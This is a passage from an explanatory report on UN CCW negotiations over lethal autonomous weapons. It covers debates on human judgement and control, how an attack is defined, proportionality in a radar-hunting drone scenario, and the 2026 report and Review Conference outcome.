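| Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots | The commander sets similar limits and must understand how the weapon works | Only a person may change the target or mission parameters | A person deactivates the weapon |

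The radar is a military objective both before and after the people arrive, and only the expected harm to civilians has changed. A weapon with a perfectly accurate sensor would still strike it, and so would a weapon restricted to targets that are military by nature. Under every approach, an operator who sees that the harm to civilians would be excessive must stop the strike, because Article 57 already requires it. The approaches differ on whether anyone has to be watching, and on what the commander should do if nobody can intervene.

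Supporters of life-cycle control could still approve the mission without the data link if the commander reasonably thought that civilians were unlikely to come near the radars. Under the ICRC's approach, the commander would also have to ask whether a weapon with a link was feasible. If displaced people were already moving through the region, their arrival would be foreseeable, and the commander would have to shorten, move or cancel the mission.

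A rough calculation shows why area and duration matter. Suppose that in each hour there is a 5 per cent chance that civilians will arrive near any given radar, independently of the others. For n radars and t hours, the chance that this happens at least once is:

P = 1 − 0.95^(n × t)

With six radars and three hours, P is about 60 per cent, though this somewhat overstates the danger because the weapon may already have destroyed some of the radars. If the commander shrinks the area to one containing two radars and cuts the mission to one hour, P falls to about 10 per cent. Tighter limits can therefore replace much of the supervision, but not all of it. The ICRC pointed out in September that the draft measures set no precise limits on area or duration, so commanders would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

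### One attack or several?

The ICRC's position paper treats each selection and engagement of a specific object as a separate attack, so four strikes on four radars would be four attacks. But the ICRC reasons that all four would begin at launch, because people must make the legal assessments and the weapon needs no human intervention after activation. It also notes that under the CCW's amended protocol on mines, several rules that usually apply to attacks take effect when someone lays a mine. The commander would have to assess strikes on all the radars in the area, since nobody knows which four the weapon will find.

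Whether several strikes count as one attack also affects proportionality. Suppose that destroying one radar achieves almost nothing because its neighbours cover the gap, while destroying four opens the corridor. The commander expects the strike beside the village to kill five civilians. If the four strikes are one attack, the commander may weigh those deaths against the value of the whole corridor. If the commander must assess each strike separately, the one beside the village offers almost no advantage to weigh against five deaths and is probably unlawful.

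The ICRC takes a middle position. Each strike must be proportionate, but the commander may count its contribution to a wider attack on the air-defence system as part of its military advantage, if that wider attack is a finite event with defined limits. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must justify each by its own advantage. This seems reasonable, because it fits how armed forces plan such operations without letting them weigh civilian deaths against the value of an entire campaign.

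The ICRC treats every attack as starting at launch, so no fresh assessment is needed each time the weapon detects a radar. But an attack can then last as long as the weapon stays in the air. If it flew for 30 hours, its last strike could belong to an attack that began the day before. Roff and Moyes warned against stretching an attack like this, and the ICRC's definition prevents it only when combined with a strict limit on duration.

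Norway favours limiting how many engagements a weapon can carry out before someone has to reauthorise it. With a limit of two strikes, the commander would have to decide again after the aircraft had used half its missiles, however lawyers define an attack. But this would not protect the displaced people if the radar beside them were the first or second target.

### Air defence, human determination and reassessment

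On 1 September, the GGE discussed an Irish proposal to require that people be able to give effect to their judgements "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that nobody can intervene within seconds in air defence. It thought the proposal implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It also pointed out that attackers are judged in law by the effects they anticipated and need not predict them perfectly. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack, although an autonomous weapon's software might still do so.

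Norway replied that people would need this ability only when the law requires a judgement, which does not amount to constant direct control.

Intercepting a missile takes seconds, but an air defence battery may remain in automatic mode for days. An officer can review every few hours whether automatic mode is still safe, and switch it off when airliners start using the airspace, without approving each interception. Singapore's objection therefore rules out human approval of every interception, but not reassessment. The objection is even weaker for an aircraft that searches for radars for three hours. Finland's suggestion would not help with that aircraft unless its software could recognise the people in the field, which a sensor that detects only radar emissions cannot do.

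Israel objected more fundamentally to the words "provided they determine", which Pakistan criticised for the opposite reason. Israel feared that the words might require a human to determine whether each specific use is lawful. It argued that IHL contains no such requirement, and that people can also exercise judgement through measures they take before use. It wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome and leave open how states achieve it.

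Norway considered the same clause too weak because it suggested that a determination before activation would always be enough. Norway said that it sometimes would be, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 requires reassessment as circumstances change.

Israel's focus on outcomes fits poorly with the proportionality rule. That rule concerns the harm and advantage the attacker expects, so somebody has to form an expectation. A strike that kills no civilians may still have been unlawful if the attacker expected it to kill hundreds. The United States, which is otherwise fairly close to Israel on these questions, told the same meeting that the rules on attacks always require some assessment of a weapon's anticipated effects.

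Israel could answer that planners may make this assessment once for a whole class of missions and build it into the weapon's parameters. That might work for isolated radars in an empty desert, where missions are much alike, but it would not work for the square with the village, because the expected harm depends on who is near each radar that day.

The commander could reassess the strike during the flight without having an operator watch a screen for three hours. If a patrol reported the displaced people, the commander could call off the strike. This requires a working link and someone assigned to pass on such reports. The armed force could also program the aircraft to hold its fire whenever it loses the link, but the enemy could then protect its radars by jamming the link. A commander unwilling to accept that risk would have to rely on a shorter mission over a smaller area.

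## What have governments agreed on since 2019?

Governments have agreed only on general wording, beginning with eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the third principle, human–machine interaction may take place "at various stages of the life cycle of a weapon" and should ensure that any use of the weapon would comply with international law. The right amount of interaction depends on the operational context and on the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has never settled how long a commander may leave an autonomous weapon to search on its own.

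This wording suits the life-cycle view because it doesn't specify a stage at which a person must act. Other parts of the GGE's 2019 report dealt more directly with attacks. The United States recalled that the report required human beings to apply the rules on attacks through "a chain of responsible command and control", according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026. The report also accepted that people might need to intervene in a weapon's operation where feasible. SIPRI found that by 2019 there was consensus that autonomy in weapons cannot be unlimited, but still disagreement on whether states needed more regulation.

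### Proposals from 2022

In December 2021, the Sixth Review Conference asked the GGE on LAWS to consider proposals for possible measures. Governments submitted several proposals in 2022, but the group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) set no new standard of human control.

France, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a two-tier approach. States would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. Human control would cover the whole life cycle, and at the time of use commanders would have to set the objective, the types of target and limits on time and area, and judge whether the attack complied with IHL.

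The proposal therefore combined the two views of control. Its ban would have had little effect, since hardly any armed force wants a weapon that its own chain of command can't control. The proposal's effect depended almost entirely on how strictly states would write the second tier.

China also proposed a narrow definition of unacceptable weapons in 2022. Such a weapon would be lethal, operate without human intervention or control throughout its task, be impossible to terminate once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, any weapon that can be switched off is acceptable. The radar-hunting aircraft lacks at least three of the features, because its operator can call off strikes, it fires only at one type of radar, and it does not learn.

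Russia opposes any new prohibitions or restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods". It repeated this position in September 2026 at the Preparatory Committee for the next Review Conference, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons have advantages from the standpoint of IHL. Its approach would give other governments no common standard for judging whether a state's control is adequate.

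### The rolling text

In May 2023 the GGE agreed that states must comply with IHL throughout a weapon's life cycle. It also agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and train operators, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The limits resemble those the ICRC wants for each attack, but the GGE presented them as part of compliance across the life cycle.

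Later that year, the CCW's parties asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the Chair, in den Bosch, collected these elements in a "rolling text", a draft that he revised between rounds of talks. The July 2024 version, quoted in Article 36 (2024), dealt with control and human judgement in separate sentences. The November drafts combined them as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Digital Watch, the 8 November version would have banned LAWS without such judgement and control.

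In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) objected to the term "context-appropriate". It recalled that supporters of cluster munitions had often described them as safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that acquired them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. Human Rights Watch wanted the level of control available over a weapon to determine where a state may use it, instead of letting the context determine how much control the weapon needs. The objection is serious if each user decides what the context requires. A fixed minimum for every context would largely answer it, but governments later disagreed about whether to have one.

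| Text | Wording on control | When people exercise it |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, 2019 | "human-machine interaction" | "at various stages of the life cycle" |
| GGE report, 2023 | Compliance with IHL, with limits on targets, duration and scope | Throughout the life cycle |
| Rolling text, July 2024 | "Control" is "needed"; "human judgement is essential" | No stage named in these sentences |
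| Rolling texts, November 2024 and May 2025 | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Depends on the context |
| Rolling text, December 2025 | The same phrase | In use and "across the lifecycle" |
| Draft report, July 2026 | "human judgement and control" | Varies; constant direct control not necessary |
| Chair's suggestions, 1 September 2026 | "control and human judgment" | Directly or indirectly |

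The draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains both views of control. Box III concerns use. It prohibits states from using LAWS if the weapons' "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also describes context-appropriate human judgement and control as necessary for lawful use, and lists measures that states should take:

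- operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limit the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- ensure timely deactivation, or build in a mechanism for self-destruction or self-deactivation;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

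Box IV covers the whole life cycle, including the period before deployment. Under it, states should review new weapons and significant modifications, test weapons in realistic simulations, train personnel and reduce bias. They should also ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control "across the lifecycle".

The two boxes are compatible, but they do not carry equal weight. A state could follow all of Box IV and still break the prohibition in Box III by using a well-tested weapon where nobody can anticipate its effects. Box III also requires states to take its rules into account during design and development, so users' needs shape the earlier stages, much as SIPRI and the ICRC had recommended in 2020. However, most of the specific measures in both boxes are only things that states "should" do. The agreement was also provisional, since no part was final until the GGE had agreed on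 everything.

### The September 2026 session

By July 2026 the Chair had dropped "context-appropriate" from the main phrase. The draft report called for "human judgement and control", with four measures to put it into practice (ICRC, 2026). Belgium told the session that even this wording was a compromise for governments that had first asked for meaningful human control.

The Chair then proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase suggested ongoing human control over a weapon's operation. Australia and the UK also supported it. The United Nations transcribes the debate with speech-recognition software and does not treat the transcripts as official records, so individual words may be wrong, but the positions are clear.

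China, Pakistan and Sri Lanka wanted to return to the old word order. China regards judgement as part of control and wanted human control to be the core of the provision. Sri Lanka feared that the new word order would reduce human decision-making to technical oversight and make it harder to hold commanders criminally responsible. Norway, Belgium, Canada and Bulgaria preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the human role. The new word order partly restored the July 2024 wording, in which "human" described judgement but not control.

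In the next sentence, the Chair stated that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly". Canada understood this to include actions before or during an attack, depending on the circumstances. Sri Lanka called "indirect" a legal loophole that would let machines attack without real-time supervision, but it remained open to a compromise. Nigeria and Bangladesh objected less to the word, but did not want it to permit human involvement that was only nominal or procedural. Their concern is more useful than a complete rejection of indirect control, because even the ICRC accepts that people can control a weapon's effects without directly controlling the weapon.

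Ireland's alternative would also have allowed both forms of control, but it would have required people to make the legal judgement and remain able to apply it "throughout the operation of the system". Panama, Colombia, Pakistan and Ecuador spoke in favour, and Denmark found the proposal "particularly promising". Singapore, Finland, Germany and Israel objected. Finland suggested deleting the phrase about the operation of the system, but without it a state might argue that being able to adjust the weapon before launch was enough.

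### Are the measures mandatory?

Governments also disagreed about the status of the measures in paragraph 38. Belgium, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the ICRC wanted them to be binding. Israel proposed that measures "can include, where appropriate" those on the list. Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations.

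Norway praised the Chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. The wording may have helped keep the talks going, but it would let two governments accept the same list while one treats the measures as duties and the other as suggestions.

The United States offered a more precise compromise. It considered three measures always necessary under the rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. Deactivating the weapon or intervening in its operation would be required only where feasible. The United States also suggested a new measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an engagement, in response to Ireland's concern that a long time might pass between a person's judgement and the strike.

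The American measure would require the operator of the radar-hunting aircraft to call off the strike beside the displaced people, because the data link makes this feasible. If the state had bought an aircraft without a link, the measure might require nothing at that point. The proposal would therefore narrow the dispute over what operators must do, but not the dispute over what capabilities states must give them.

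Meanwhile, the measures became weaker. The Chair's suggestions no longer mentioned the number of engagements, which Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC wanted to restore. The ICRC also asked to restore a limit to objects that are military by nature. China instead wanted to remove scale, duration and geographical scope, leaving only the types of targets. Switzerland thought the GGE had already reduced the practical measures considerably, "perhaps already too much".

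Belgium found another gap in the clause on mission parameters, which allowed substantial changes if a human executed or authorised them. That human could be an employee of the manufacturer, so Belgium wanted the clause to specify a person operating the system. A change that such an employee executes or authorises can count as human control under a broad life-cycle view, even if nobody involved knows the circumstances of the attack.

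Delegations also disagreed on 2 September about the measures for earlier stages, though much of the disagreement was about degree. Australia wanted to restore the requirement that simulations be "realistic", while the UK wanted simulations only when necessary, according to the United Nations transcript. Australia and Singapore wanted weapons to be "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable rather than just "predictable". Some delegations proposed deleting entire paragraphs, which Ukraine opposed.

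### The adopted report

The GGE adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on the evening of Friday 4 September. A week later, in den Bosch presented it to the Preparatory Committee. The United Nations transcript indicates that the adopted elements include:

- a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict";
- a specification of how people exercise them, with relevant measures;
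- measures to reduce risks at various stages of the life cycle.

The report therefore kept the new word order and still covers both use and the life cycle. The reference to law applicable in armed conflict matches a suggestion the United States had made during the session. Pakistan had argued against confining the text to that law because some obligations arise before any attack.

The paragraph numbers changed during the final week. The clause on mission parameters was 38(c) on 1 September but 36D in the text under discussion on 4 September, and legal reviews moved from paragraph 39 to 37. Comments on "paragraph 36" from July or early September may therefore not apply to paragraph 36 of the adopted report.

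Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said that, in its understanding, the text's references to control and human judgement did not create a legal standard beyond existing IHL or require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript. It understood 36D as allowing a weapon to act autonomously within parameters that a human had already authorised. It took "must" in the text to reflect each state's existing obligations. It called the text a "technical reference" and did not want the elements to become the basis for a binding treaty.

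Türkiye's reading does not bind other governments, but it shows that agreeing on a phrase may settle little. The ICRC also derives its requirement of control from existing IHL, so it and Türkiye can agree that the report restates the law while disagreeing on what the law requires a commander to be able to do.

Austria told the Preparatory Committee that the outcome was "quite below our expectations". It complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

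### The Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the Seventh Review Conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026, endorse the elements and decide by consensus on future work. The number of countries that accepted the rolling text as a sufficient basis for negotiations rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

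Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations, with a draft protocol due in 2027. On 23 October, Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant CCW committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of that period. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) also reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations. Nine abstained, and Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Russia and the United States preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

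The conference agreed on less than Schialer had proposed. Governments extended the talks for two years to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The GGE will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

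Stop Killer Robots reported that 98 states had supported a legally binding instrument by halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign called the final mandate "watered-down", and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament affairs, considered the outcome a significant achievement, although Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Because the GGE works by consensus, any one of Russia, the United States or Israel could still prevent it from recommending a binding protocol.
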